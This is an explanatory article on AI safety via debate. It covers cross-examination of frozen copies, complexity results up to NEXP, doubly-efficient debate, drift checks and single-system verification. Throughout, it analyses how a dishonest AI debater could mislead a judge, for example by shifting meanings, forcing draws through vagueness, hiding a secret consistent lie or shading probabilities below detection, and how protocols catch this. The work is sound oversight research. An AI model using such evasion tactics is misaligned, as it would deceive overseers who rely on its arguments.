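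A commenter doubted this, because two identical people racing to solve different puzzles will each concentrate on their own and know little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters would share activations (the intermediate values a neural network computes) as well as the same trained model, as if one system were answering twice, though this detail was fairly uncertain. If the assumption fails, the honest debater picks wrong halves, and a single wrong pick is enough to lose. A debater who predicts correctly 90% of the time would get ten choices in a row right only 35% of the time.

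If the assumption holds, the dishonest debater wants its copies to agree with each other without its opponent knowing what they will agree on, but its opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they cannot coordinate in secret. If a team settles on rock, its opponents know and play paper. If teammates pick moves at random, they match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would stick with, and worry that training on it could produce strange or unstable behaviour.

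The copy should not be able to guess how the debate went, because it would then know which answer was convenient. How much this matters depends on when the honest debater questions it. If the honest debater asks before choosing what to attack, the copy has nothing to guess, because the choice will depend on its answer. For example, if the copy expects an attack on the prime count and so includes 5, the honest debater attacks the addition instead. If the honest debater has already chosen, a copy that guesses the choice correctly will agree with the live debater, and no contradiction will appear.

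A question's wording can also reveal which claim is in dispute, as "Since you say there are two, do you count 5?" does and "What does 'between 5 and 10' mean?" does not. Follow-up questions carry some of the same risk, because a copy frozen after an earlier answer retains the question that led to it. The honest debater has to phrase questions neutrally, which is harder for a subtle point in 200 characters than for a range of numbers.

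The judge must also recognise the contradiction, and the 2020 rules try to make this easy. The judge should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so convincing evidence that a debater has lied or misled is enough to decide the debate. Finding one lie is much easier than weighing two whole arguments, but the judge still has to see that two statements conflict. "The volume of ice under the water" and "the water the iceberg pushes aside" sound the same to a layperson, but for this iceberg they differ by 20 litres. If the judge misses such differences, the dishonest debater does best by varying its answers, but if the judge treats every difference in wording as a lie, honest debaters will lose too.

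A dishonest debater might avoid the dilemma by never saying anything definite. Barnes and colleagues regard this as the main threat to their argument. They reply that a debater needs definite claims to make progress. Suppose the honest debater asks a copy whether it agrees with a claim C, and the copy answers that C is badly framed and neither true nor false. The live debater shouldn't then be able to rely on C, because the honest debater can show the judge that answer.

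This works for claims the dishonest argument depends on, as long as the judge notices the dependence. It is weaker where vagueness is reasonable. An honest biologist asked whether viruses are alive might say that the question is badly framed and then go on to argue about viruses. A dishonest debater can use the same reply to evade the question. If the judge can't tell an evasion from a fair complaint, the debate may end in a draw, which may be all the dishonest debater needs. Barnes and colleagues note that cross-examination could create new ways to force a draw.

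### Writing the meaning down instead

Restoring copies of a debater is an elaborate way of making someone stick to what they said, and there are more ordinary ones.

The debaters could agree on definitions before they start. A few characters would be enough to clarify "between 5 and 10", and Barnes and Christiano did something similar for the original problems by having a person settle what each question meant. This works when people know in advance which words will cause trouble, but in the iceberg debates nobody would have thought to define "the iceberg". Definitions can be ambiguous too, and a dishonest debater can help write them.

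A stricter version has each debater write out its whole argument first, which is close to the list of claims that Barnes gave up as unworkable. If every claim needs three supporting claims and the argument goes ten levels deep, it contains about 29,500 small arguments, or some 7.4 million characters at 250 characters each. A debate follows one path through these, so it needs only ten of them, or 2,500 characters. Cross-examination is meant to secure the same commitment without anyone writing out the rest, because the frozen copy can supply any part of the argument on request.

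A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post proposed something less extreme. Each debater writes a detailed argument in language the judge can follow, reads the other's argument, and may quote short passages during the debate. The honest debater looks for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If the honest debater challenges a statement as unsupported, the opponent has to reply by quoting the sentences that support it. The judge never has to read either document in full.

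The reply accepted that this method works and said it is close to how debate would probably run in practice. However, the method suits only arguments short enough for the debaters to write out, whereas the original hope was for short debates about enormously long arguments.

When an argument is short enough to write out in full, the written version seems better than cross-examination in several ways. The text stays the same, so nobody has to repeat a question to find out whether an odd answer was an accident. The honest debater can read the opponent's whole case instead of having to predict parts of it. There is also no risk that the text will guess why someone is consulting it, as a copy of the opponent could try to do.

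A written argument can't answer a question that its author didn't anticipate. If the dishonest debater wrote "there are two primes between 5 and 10" and never listed them, quoting the sentence doesn't reveal whether the debater counted 5. The honest debater can complain that the claim lacks support, but the opponent then writes the supporting sentence knowing what the complaint is about, and can again pick the convenient reading. A frozen copy of the author can be asked the same question without knowing about the complaint. This suggests using a written argument wherever it is short enough and asking a copy about the words in it.

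## The complexity result: from PSPACE to NEXP

Questioning a copy of a debater is most useful when the full argument is too long for anyone to write down, and complexity theory makes this idea precise. Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. Their claim is about an idealised game in which the debaters are perfect and the judge is a fast program that makes no mistakes.

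### Why plain debate stops at PSPACE

Suppose a debate has twenty statements of 250 characters each, or 5,000 characters in all. Even with only 27 symbols (the letters and a space), there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible debates, so no computer could list them in practice. But a computer with little memory and unlimited time could work out which side wins if both play perfectly.

To determine who wins a twenty-statement debate, a polynomial-space machine writes down one complete debate and runs the judge's program on it. It then tries each other possible last statement in turn, running the judge again and recording whether any last statement wins for the debater who makes it. This determines who wins from the position after nineteen statements. The machine keeps that result, erases the rest, and moves on to the next possible nineteenth statement, eventually working back to the opening statement.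 At any moment its memory holds one transcript, one note per statement, and whatever the judge's program needs.

A judge who works in polynomial time can read only a polynomial number of characters, so making the debate longer doesn't put it beyond the reach of a polynomial-space search. Any question that plain debate can settle is therefore in PSPACE.

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that games of this kind correspond exactly to PSPACE. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys rule changes that barely affect this limit. The class is still PSPACE if one player moves at random, or if the players encode their moves suitably and the referee reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. In all these versions, both players see and remember everything that has happened.

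### Halving a long computation

Irving and colleagues show how to debate a computation that takes exponentially many steps but uses little memory. The method is the same as for the prime count, except that the debaters divide the computation's steps instead of a range of numbers. Alice states the result and the state of the computation halfway through, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left.

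For example, suppose the task is to start with 7 and multiply by 3 eight times, keeping only the last two digits each time. The sequence is 7, 21, 63, 89, 67, 01, 03, 09, 27, so the answer is 27. Alice claims it is 47.

1. Alice has to say what the number was after four steps. She truthfully says 67. Bob disputes the second half, because 67 does not lead to 47 in four steps.
2. She says the number after six steps was 83, which does lead to 47 in two more. Bob disputes the stretch from step four to step six.
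3. She says the number after five steps was 61, which does lead to 83. Bob disputes the step from 67 to 61.

The judge multiplies 67 by 3, gets 201, and sees that the last two digits are 01. As with the primes, Alice could have put her false step elsewhere, but she could not have avoided making one. Irving and colleagues note that this works only when the computation is deterministic, where each state determines the next.

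In the example, the whole state of the computation is a two-digit number. If the computer instead had a trillion bits of memory, a single state would fill more than 300 million pages at 3,000 digits a page, and the debaters would need to present one at every halving. An even harder case is a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and may use a comparable number of memory cells. Alice can only describe its states loosely, so she can change what her description means, as in the earlier example of the long computation.

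The debaters could avoid stating whole states by discussing single cells, but the debate could then last 2¹⁰⁰ rounds. In the simple machines that theorists use, a cell's contents depend only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier. Alice could defend "this cell holds a 1 at the end" by giving the contents of the three cells that produced it, and Bob could dispute one of those, so each round goes back only one step. They can't skip to the halfway point, because the cell's contents may depend on an enormous number of cells there.

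Exponential-time problems like this make up the class EXP, which contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP. Theorists expect some problems in EXP to need more than polynomial memory, though nobody has proved it.

### Treating the copies' usual answers as a commitment

The 2020 argument starts from a copy of Alice, the dishonest debater, frozen at the beginning of the game. Bob, the honest debater, can ask the copy for the value of any single bit of memory at any step. Nobody could ask about every bit at every step, but for each one the copy has some probability of answering 0 and some probability of answering 1.

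Barnes and colleagues take the case where each bit has an answer that the copies give more than half the time. Write S*ₖ* for the state made up of the most common answers about step *k*. The states S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on form a complete history of the computation, though Alice has never written it down. If S₀ is the correct starting state and the last one contains the false result, at least one step in this history must be wrong. (If S₀ is itself wrong, Bob can dispute one of its bits directly, since the judge knows how the computation starts.)

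Bob works from what Alice's copies would say, as if she had published the whole history, so he can ignore her loose descriptions of the states. At each halving, he checks whether the state at the start of the disputed stretch leads to the state in the middle. If it doesn't, he disputes the first half. If it does, the middle state can't lead to the end state, so he disputes the second half.

Eventually they reach a single step, from S*ⱼ* to S*ⱼ*₊₁, and the live Alice must state the few bits involved. Her copies' usual answers for these bits break the machine's rule, so any values that obey it must differ from those answers in at least one place. She therefore either states a step that the judge can see is wrong or contradicts her copies on some bit, in which case Bob asks fresh copies about that bit.

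If each copy gives the usual answer with probability of at least one half, the chance that ten copies all fail to give it is at most

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024.

Twenty questions would reduce Alice's chance of escape to less than one in a million, and the number needed does not depend on the length of the computation.

The post by Barnes and colleagues works through only the case where every bit has a majority answer, and it links to a separate proof of the full result. A short argument covers the remaining case, where some bit has no majority answer. For example, a copy might say 0 half the time and 1 half the time, or sometimes refuse to answer. Whatever value the live Alice states for that bit, each copy fails to give that value at least half the time. If Bob knows which bit this is and the judge treats a refusal as a failure to support Alice's value, Bob can ask about that bit and the 1/1024 calculation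 applies again, so an even split is no safer for Alice than a consistent lie.

Once the copies' usual answers are fixed, Bob could name the faulty step straight away instead of halving. With 2¹⁰⁰ steps and 2¹⁰⁰ cells, he can point to the error in 200 binary digits, 100 for the step and 100 for the cell. This resembles step checking, except that nobody has to write out the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the answer depends on every bit of the input, the number of bits the judge reads in a debate must grow at least with the logarithm of the input's length.

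### From a long computation to a long solution

An exponential-time computation has only one correct history, and each copy of the honest debater can work it out. For the other problems in NEXP, Alice also has to commit to a solution that may be exponentially long.

Take the earlier question of whether three colours are enough for 2¹⁰⁰ tiles under a rule about which pairs must differ. Alice says three colours are enough and Bob says they aren't. If Bob is right, every possible colouring gives the same colour to some pair that must differ. The most common answers of Alice's copies amount to a colouring, so they contain such a pair too. Bob names it, which takes 200 binary digits, and the judge applies the rule to confirm that the two tiles must differ. The live Alice then has to state their colours. If they match, she loses. If they differ, at least one is not what her copies usually say,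 and Bob asks ten copies about it. (If some tile has no colour that most copies agree on, he asks about that tile instead.)

When Alice is right, her copies all answer from a valid colouring and Bob finds nothing to attack. But a valid colouring is never unique, because swapping red and blue everywhere gives another. If one honest copy used the original and another used the swapped version, they would contradict each other even though Alice's claim was true. The copies need to choose the same colouring without conferring. An unlimited debater can do this by always using the valid colouring that comes first in dictionary order. A debater with limited ability could find it much easier to know that a solution exists than to know which one its copies will choose.

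Questioning one debater's copies reaches NEXP but cannot go beyond it. The judge can read only questions of polynomial length, so a copy could face at most exponentially many. A complete plan for Alice is a table with one answer for each question in each situation, so it is exponentially long. Given the table, a computer can try every line of attack open to Bob in exponential time. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions are at most exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time.

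This sketch ignores plans that Alice picks at random, which could take far longer to write down. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, had already studied games in which players lack information or forget, and such games cover the random case as well. A frozen copy is a player that has forgotten part of the game. Feigenbaum's survey gives the following results for a fast referee and two players of unlimited power, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no":

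| What the players know | Problems the referee can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see and remember everything | PSPACE |
| Each remembers their own play but doesn't see all of the other's | EXP |
| The "yes" player forgets and the other doesn't | NEXP |
| The "no" player forgets and the other doesn't | coNEXP |

(The second row assumes that the number of rounds can grow with the question. The class coNEXP is NEXP with "yes" and "no" swapped. It covers questions such as whether three colours are *not* enough.)

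Making one player forget therefore helps more than hiding information from the players. A poker player can't see the opponent's cards but remembers every bet. In a debate, a player with that kind of memory can adjust each answer to fit the earlier ones. A player who forgets has to answer each question without knowing what they were asked or said before.

The 2020 rules let each debater question the other's copies, so both sides forget, a case the table doesn't cover. Since the judge could rely on either side's copies, these rules must reach both NEXP and coNEXP. If they reached exactly NEXP, then NEXP and coNEXP would be equal, which theorists don't expect. It is safer to read the 2020 claim as a minimum for the symmetric rules, and as the exact answer when only one debater has copies. For games where both players forget, Feigenbaum reports only an almost exact classification.

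### What Bob has to know

Debate also differs from the older games that Feigenbaum describes, in which each player picks a complete plan at random before the start and sticks to it. A forgetful player in those games never contradicts itself, but its opponent doesn't know which plan it picked. Barnes and colleagues assume almost the reverse for debate. Alice's copies may contradict each other, but Bob can predict how they will answer.

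The 2020 argument fails if Alice can keep her plan secret. Suppose she privately picks a colouring with a single bad pair, placed at random among an astronomical number of pairs, and all her copies know the colouring. They will answer every question consistently. Bob knows that three colours aren't enough, so there must be a bad pair somewhere. But he can only guess where it is, and asking the copies about a few thousand tiles will almost certainly not find it.

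Barnes and colleagues therefore need the two debaters to share what they know and the copies to be unable to confer. The shared knowledge produces the instability they worried about in their rock-paper-scissors example. If each team of two could secretly agree on a random move, the game would have an ordinary equilibrium in which each team plays each move a third of the time. Without secrecy, that equilibrium disappears. Secrecy would make play more stable, but it would also help a dishonest debater avoid being caught, so the 2020 design gives up the stability.

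### The link to proofs with several provers

Theorists knew a way to catch secret but consistent lies long before anyone proposed AI debate. In a multi-prover interactive proof, a fast verifier questions two or more provers with unlimited computing power. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. They can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but the verifier must reject a false one with probability at least two thirds, whatever they do. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that the problems a verifier can settle this way are exactly those in NEXP, a result written as MIP = NEXP.

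The second prover does a similar job to the frozen copy. The verifier might ask the first prover about four related parts of the solution and the second prover about only one of them, picked at random. If the first prover changes an answer to make the four fit together, the second can't tell which one was changed. If one answer in four is changed, the verifier notices a mismatch a quarter of the time, and it can repeat the test until a liar is very unlikely to pass.

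That deals with shifting answers but not with the single bad pair of tiles, which two provers could agree on in advance. A random check of one pair in an astronomical number would almost certainly miss it. In the 1991 proof, the provers must encode their solution as the values of a polynomial, so that even one error in the original shows up in a large fraction of the possible checks. The verifier can then find an error with random checks, without a second expert who knows where it is. In debate, the honest opponent finds the error, so the encoding is unnecessary.

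The encoding would also be a problem for debate because it requires the judge's own rule to be a formula. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes

1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

This gives the right result for zeros and ones, but the proof also uses other numbers. Putting in 5 and 7 gives −23, which has no meaning as a judgment, but the verifier needs such values to catch inconsistencies. If one of the judge's steps is deciding whether a scientific study has a serious flaw, a person can answer yes or no, but nobody can say what the verdict would be if the study's sample were "5" adequate.

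Theorists represent a person's judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. If everyone can consult an oracle that answers at random, the multi-prover theorem no longer covers all of the corresponding version of NEXP. The argument with frozen copies still works because the judge only has to ask the oracle an ordinary question when checking the disputed step. This is a considerable advantage for a human judge, but the argument requires a stronger assumption about the debaters. They must compete and play perfectly, whereas in a multi-prover proof all the provers may conspire against the verifier.

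### Other proposals on the same scale

In 2020 alignment researchers also used complexity classes to compare other proposals for training AI systems. They modelled the human as a polynomial-time program that can consult the trained model, and assumed that training finds the best possible model for the given reward. The table lists the classes they proved these proposals can reach.

| Proposal | Class it reaches |
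|---|---|
| Imitation: a model learns to copy a person's answers | P |
| Plain debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification: a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model itself | EXP |
| Market making: one model predicts what a judge will conclude, and another looks for arguments that change the prediction | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers to text of any length | Every yes-or-no problem that a computer can always settle |

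The entries are lower bounds, and their order partly reflects how much effort people have put into finding better ones. The original proofs gave amplification only PSPACE. A proof of a few lines raised this to EXP, using the cell-by-cell method that failed for plain debate. The person asks the model what a given cell holds at a given step. They work out the correct answer by asking the model about the three cells at the previous step that determine it and applying the machine's rule. A model that agrees with this procedure on every question must be right about the first step, therefore about the second, and so on to the end.

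It works here because the model gives one answer to each question, regardless of what led up to it. In plain debate, Alice's answer about a cell can depend on how the argument reached it. The frozen copies give debate the fixed answers that amplification has by construction.

The last row relies on a bigger assumption. A pointer is a short label for a text that may be far too long to read, and the person follows it to read one small piece at a time. In the proof for amplification, each step of the computation changes one piece and passes the pointers on, so the size of the memory no longer matters. Someone has to guarantee that the text behind a pointer hasn't changed, which is close to the problem that cross-examination was meant to solve. A high position in this table is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer a proposal.

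### How much the assumptions matter

The NEXP result needs more help from its assumptions than the PSPACE one does.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the honest debater also has to know what the opponent's copies would say about each step. With limited debaters, debate can settle a much smaller class of problems, and later protocols try to require less computing power. Critics argue that if perfect play would solve problems that no physical machine can solve, then no trained model will be a perfect player, so an argument that perfect players are honest doesn't show that trained models will be.

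Defenders compare the theorem to a proof that a learning algorithm finds the best strategy when it has unlimited data and memory. Engineers never have unlimited data, but they still trust an algorithm more if it would work under ideal conditions. This seems a fair defence of the theorem as a first test. A protocol has a basic fault if a perfect liar can beat a perfect truth-teller, and plain debate has this fault whenever an argument depends on a state too big to describe. But passing the test is little evidence of how a protocol will behave in training, when both debaters are far from perfect.

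The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. The whole debate comes down to one small check, and the dishonest debater chooses where to put the false step, so a judge's average accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a judge gets only one kind of step in a billion wrong, and those steps are spread evenly through a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The dishonest debater would have about 10²¹ places to hide an error, and would need only one where a false step can lead to the conclusion it wants.

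The proof assumes that the honest debater is perfectly consistent, so showing a single contradiction is enough to win. If honest copies gave a wrong answer just 1% of the time, an opponent who asked ten of them about the same bit would get at least one wrong answer nearly 10% of the time. In practice, the judge would need some other way to tell an honest mistake from a lie.

Complexity classes also describe how work grows as questions get longer, not how hard a particular question is. A person can solve a small puzzle from NP in a few minutes but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. So the result doesn't show that a ten-minute debate with cross-examination will settle a question that a ten-minute debate without it won't.

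Finally, each of these problems comes with a rule that a judge can apply to a small piece, such as a pair of tiles or a single step of a machine. Many questions people want AI systems to answer have no such rule. If two debaters disagree about whether a new tax will raise unemployment over the next ten years, cross-examination can make each commit to a detailed account of what will happen, but no one has a rule for finding a wrong step in either account.

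## Later proofs with limited debaters and few human judgments

The NEXP proof gives the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no trained model will have. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues sought guarantees for more realistic debaters. In their doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, regardless of the task's size. The dishonest debater may still use unlimited computation.

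The motivating example is a model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage matters, but having lawyers read a whole contract to produce one training example is too expensive. If two models debate the draft and narrow their disagreement to one sentence, a person has to read only that sentence.

In the formal definition, debater A claims that the answer to a question is yes and debater B disputes it. Whichever debater is right must be able to win more than half the time by arguing honestly, whatever the other does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result then makes the verdict as reliable as needed.

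An oracle again represents human judgment. The debaters consult it by predicting what people would say, using what they learned in training. The judge consults it by asking actual people, and only this takes human time. After training, models A and B still debate, but without consulting people, and users accept A's answer unless B objects.

### Selective reading instead of copies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two protocols for the case where people always agree, so that each question to them has one fixed answer. Only the second protocol uses cross-examination.

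Without cross-examination, the debaters keep halving the computation as before, which takes about twenty rounds for a million steps. A has to state the whole memory in each round, so with a 100,000-bit memory, the judge has to read about two million bits.

With cross-examination, the debaters use step checking, and B also lists the earlier entries that the disputed step depends on. Suppose the step is a 1,000-bit question to a person. Its bits may be scattered among a million entries, so B needs about twenty bits to say where each one is. The judge reads roughly 21,000 bits, about a hundredth as many, and the size of the memory no longer matters.

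Both protocols need at most one human judgment, and an honest debater only has to run the computation once or twice. Neither involves questioning a copy. In the 2020 argument, copies stood in for a text too long for anyone to write. Here A can write the text, so no copies are needed, and the judge can read only part of it.

The same is true when A has to find a solution as well as defend it. In the NEXP result, a solution could be exponentially long and existed only as the answers that copies would give. In the 2023 version, A starts by writing the solution down, such as a plan for answering a research question, with reasons for each part. The debaters then argue about the procedure for checking it, and the judge still needs at most one human judgment.

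The theorem assumes that A already has the solution, so it doesn't show that a model could find one. It also covers only arguments that a person could check by reading all of them, given enough time. That condition protects the honest debater from obfuscated arguments, because B can always follow the check from beginning to end. (A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, tries to cope with arguments that B can't follow in this way.)

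### A random draw that neither side controls

People often disagree, and recording the majority view at each step can distort the result. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. If 60% of people would call each of 100 borderline studies flawed, following the majority view would exclude all 100, while a person working through them would exclude about 60.

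The 2023 protocol for uncertain judgments therefore draws each answer at random, with the right probability. A claims that following the plan leads to "yes" with a probability of at least two thirds, and B disputes this. For each step of the plan:

1. A states the probability that the answer at this step is yes, given the earlier entries it depends on. For one doubtful study, A might say there is a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed.
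2. The debaters make the random draw with fresh copies of each other, as before, and A writes "yes" unless the combined number is above the stated probability.
3. B either lets the step stand or stops the debate. An honest B stops it if A's probability is too far from B's own estimate.

If B stops the debate, the judge asks many people that one question. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and otherwise B wins. If B never stops the debate, the entry at the last step decides who wins.

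Suppose A wants the doubtful study included, which requires the combined number to be above 0.75. That should happen a quarter of the time. If the debaters gave their numbers in turn and B said 0.7, A could reply 0.2 and get 0.9. The copy of A can't do this because it doesn't know what number the copy of B gave. As long as the copy of B answers at random, the study is still included only a quarter of the time.

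This requires much less of a copy than catching a change of meaning does. The copy of A may know the whole debate and which result A wants, as long as it doesn't know the other number. A must also state its probability before the draw, because otherwise it could turn a "no" into a "yes" by raising that probability slightly.

A dice roll that neither debater controls would work just as well as the copies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, using random numbers from an outside source instead of copies. So although they state the theorem for debate with cross-examination, it gives little reason to think that questioning copies exposes dishonest arguments.

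### How small errors add up

A dishonest debater could shade every probability by an amount too small to notice. Over a thousand steps the shading could change the conclusion. How much damage it does depends on the plan, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *K*, the Lipschitz constant. Compare the real population, *O*, with an imaginary one, *O*′, whose answers have slightly different probabilities. A plan is *K*-Lipschitz if, for every input,

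|P(plan ends in yes with *O*) − P(plan ends in yes with *O*′)| < *K* × (largest difference between *O* and *O*′ on any question).

So if no probability moves by more than one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" moves by less than *K* points.

If the plan is only to ask one person one question, *K* is about 1. Asking thousands of people the same question and taking the majority answer is also fairly stable. If 70% would say yes, opinion has to move by twenty points before the majority changes, so a *K* of 5 is enough.

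A contract is much less stable. Suppose it passes only if a reviewer accepts all 100 clauses, and each clause has a 99.9% chance of acceptance. The contract passes about 90% of the time. If the chance for each clause drops by one percentage point to 98.9%, the contract passes only 33% of the time, so *K* is at least 57.

The number of human judgments the judge needs grows with *K*² and does not depend on the number of steps. This reduces human work only if *K*² is well below the number of steps, which it isn't for the contract. A person could read all 100 clauses with much less effort.

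### About 20 million judgments

The theorem says that the number of judgments is constant for a given *K*, and the protocol includes the constants. The judge needs

192 × *d*² × ln 100 judgments, where *d* = 150*K*.

For *K* = 1 this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers to one disputed question. In 2026, Holland and colleagues reprinted the protocol with the same constants.

| Plan | *K* | Judgments if B stops the debate |
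|---|---|---|
| Ask one person one question | 1 | 20 million |
| Majority vote, 70% of people agree | 5 | 500 million |
| All 100 clauses must pass | 57 or more | 65 billion or more |

The number is large because the judge has to notice very small errors. With *K* = 1, A loses if its stated probability differs by more than 1/600 (about 0.17 percentage points) from the share the judge measures. Halving the margin of error in a poll takes four times as many people.

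The proof requires far more answers than necessary. With a tighter bound on sampling error, which Holland and colleagues use in part of their work, 3.3 million answers would give the same guarantee. The 2023 guarantee is that A wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true and at most 40% when it is false. If we accept 57% and 46% instead, the same proof works with *d* = 15*K*, and the two changes together reduce the number to about 33,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used different constants in the Lean version and tell readers to trust those if in doubt. Still, 33,000 is a lot of people to ask about one study's methods, and a single debate with win rates of 57% and 46% is weak evidence of whether the claim is true. Even at 60% and 40%, it takes about 130 debates to reach 99% confidence in the majority result.

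The accuracy required of the honest debater is a bigger problem. For *K* = 1, its estimate of what people would say must be within about 0.08 percentage points of the true figure. In the proof, the debater gets this accuracy by sampling its own predictions of human answers, about 50 million times per step for a plan of 1,000 steps. But a model's predictions may be wrong. Suppose an honest A believes that 80% of people would call a study flawed, and the true figure is 75%. A dishonest B can stop the debate there and win, even if A's overall conclusion is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with judges who are consistently wrong about some questions.

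### Reading 23 bits

In 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead studied how much the judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge can read and still be certain of the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays well. The debaters can write as much as they like.

Their main tool is step checking on a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice argues that the circuit's output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob argues that it is 1 and points to one gate. To check that gate, the judge reads

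log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits,

which is where the figure of 23 bits for a million gates comes from. Every doubling of the circuit adds only one bit, so a trillion gates need 43.

Suppose the true output is 1, so Alice is the dishonest debater. If she writes the correct value for every gate, the output is 1, and Bob points to that. If she writes 0 for the output, at least one gate's value must be inconsistent with its inputs, and Bob points to that gate. If the true output is 0, Alice writes the correct values and Bob has nothing to point to.

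In another method, nobody writes out the computation. The debaters start at the output gate and take turns picking one of the current gate's inputs, until they reach a bit of the question. The judge reads the path they took, which is one bit longer than the depth of the circuit. For a million gates arranged in a tree of 20 levels, that is 21 bits. If the gates form 1,000 levels, it is 1,001 bits, and the judge would read far less if the computation were written out.

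Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply step checking to the judge. Their method works for any debate whose judge is a polynomial-time program that reads the whole transcript. The debaters argue as before, and then Alice writes out every step the judge's program would take on that transcript. Bob points to a step that is wrong, and the new judge checks only that one. If the original judge would have read a million bits, the new judge reads a few dozen. Plain debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, so this version can too, with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question.

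They prove the converse too. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each place to look based on the earlier bits, can reach only about a million different places in the transcript. A judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log *n* can reach only polynomially many places, so the debaters can leave out the rest of the transcript. The problems that a judge can settle by reading that few bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, where "/poly" means that the judge may also use a polynomial-length help sheet that is the same for all questions of a given length. Letting the judge choose at random where to look barely reduces the number of bits needed for questions that depend on every bit of the input.

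Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit question requires reading only around 20 bits, however hard it is. This is a little too low, because the number also depends on the size of the judge's original program. For a question of length *n*, the formula gives 43 bits if the program needs *n*² gates and 63 if it needs *n*³, which are still tiny numbers.

A few dozen bits may still take a person a lot of work. Most of them give the address of a gate, and the judge needs a complete description of the circuit to find that gate. The debaters also have unlimited computing power again, and no gate depends on a human judgment. If a step did depend on whether a study is flawed, the 23 bits would identify the study, and the judge would then have to find out what people think of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how human judgments and limited debaters would change the count, and whether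 debates between language models would follow the formula.

### Checking for drift across rounds

In the protocol for uncertain judgments, B can challenge only the current step. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can win with many different transcripts, so a correct verdict leaves much of the transcript's other information undetermined. For example, A can shift its probabilities slightly in one direction in every round and still win. With *K* = 1, shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points have almost no effect on who wins.

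They therefore also let B stop the debate on the grounds that A's probabilities have drifted over the last *W* rounds. The judge polls people about every step in that window, subtracts the measured share from A's figure, and adds up the signed differences. Honest errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of *W*. If A shades its figures in one direction, the sum grows in proportion to *W*. Over 100 rounds, a steady bias adds up to 100 times its size in a single round, while random errors add up to only about 10 times theirs.

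With a window of 400 rounds, the check detects a steady bias of about 0.03 percentage points. Holland and colleagues prove that a debater who shades by at least that much wins less than 1% of the time against an honest B, and that an honest A with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. Only the judge does extra sampling in each round. With the printed constants, polling people on 400 steps takes about 18 billion judgments.

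This check compares A with the public and doesn't look for contradictions between A's own answers. It also works only against steady shading, because a debater that shades up in one round and down in the next keeps the sum close to zero and can still leave a recognisable pattern. Holland and colleagues present the check as a step towards a solution and don't claim that it stops a debater from conveying anything else.

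### Whether one AI system is enough

All these protocols need two models of similar ability, one of them honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether a single untrusted system could convince the judge. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that it can for every problem in PSPACE, if the problem has an exact mathematical definition. That theorem does not extend to computations that can consult a black box such as human judgment, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that no single-system method works for all of them. If a result depends on 10,000 human judgments and changes if any one of them is wrong, a judge with no opposing debater to point out a false one would have to check them all.

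Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the kind of task. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the human answers, say 1%, are wrong. The method for robust tasks has three parts:

1. The system lists every question it would put to people, with the answers, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can't change the list later without the fingerprint giving it away.
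2. It proves, using a short cryptographic argument, that the listed answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The judge picks 200 entries at random, and people check whether those answers are right.

If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is about 13%, and repeating the procedure reduces it further. If no more than 1% are wrong, the result is still correct because the task is robust. The number of checks is two divided by the share of errors the task tolerates, so it doesn't depend on the length of the list.

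Like a frozen copy, the fingerprint commits the system to its answers before the system knows which of them the judge will ask about. But it works only when the system can write out the whole list, and it is only as secure as the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have a version that is secure against a cheater with unlimited computing power, though it needs more human judgments when some questions depend on earlier answers.

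Their other method needs only one query and no robustness, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough that checking it at one random point almost certainly exposes any false answer. A database can be put in this form, but human judgment can't, because the judge would need answers to questions that mean nothing to a person, as in the older proofs with several provers.

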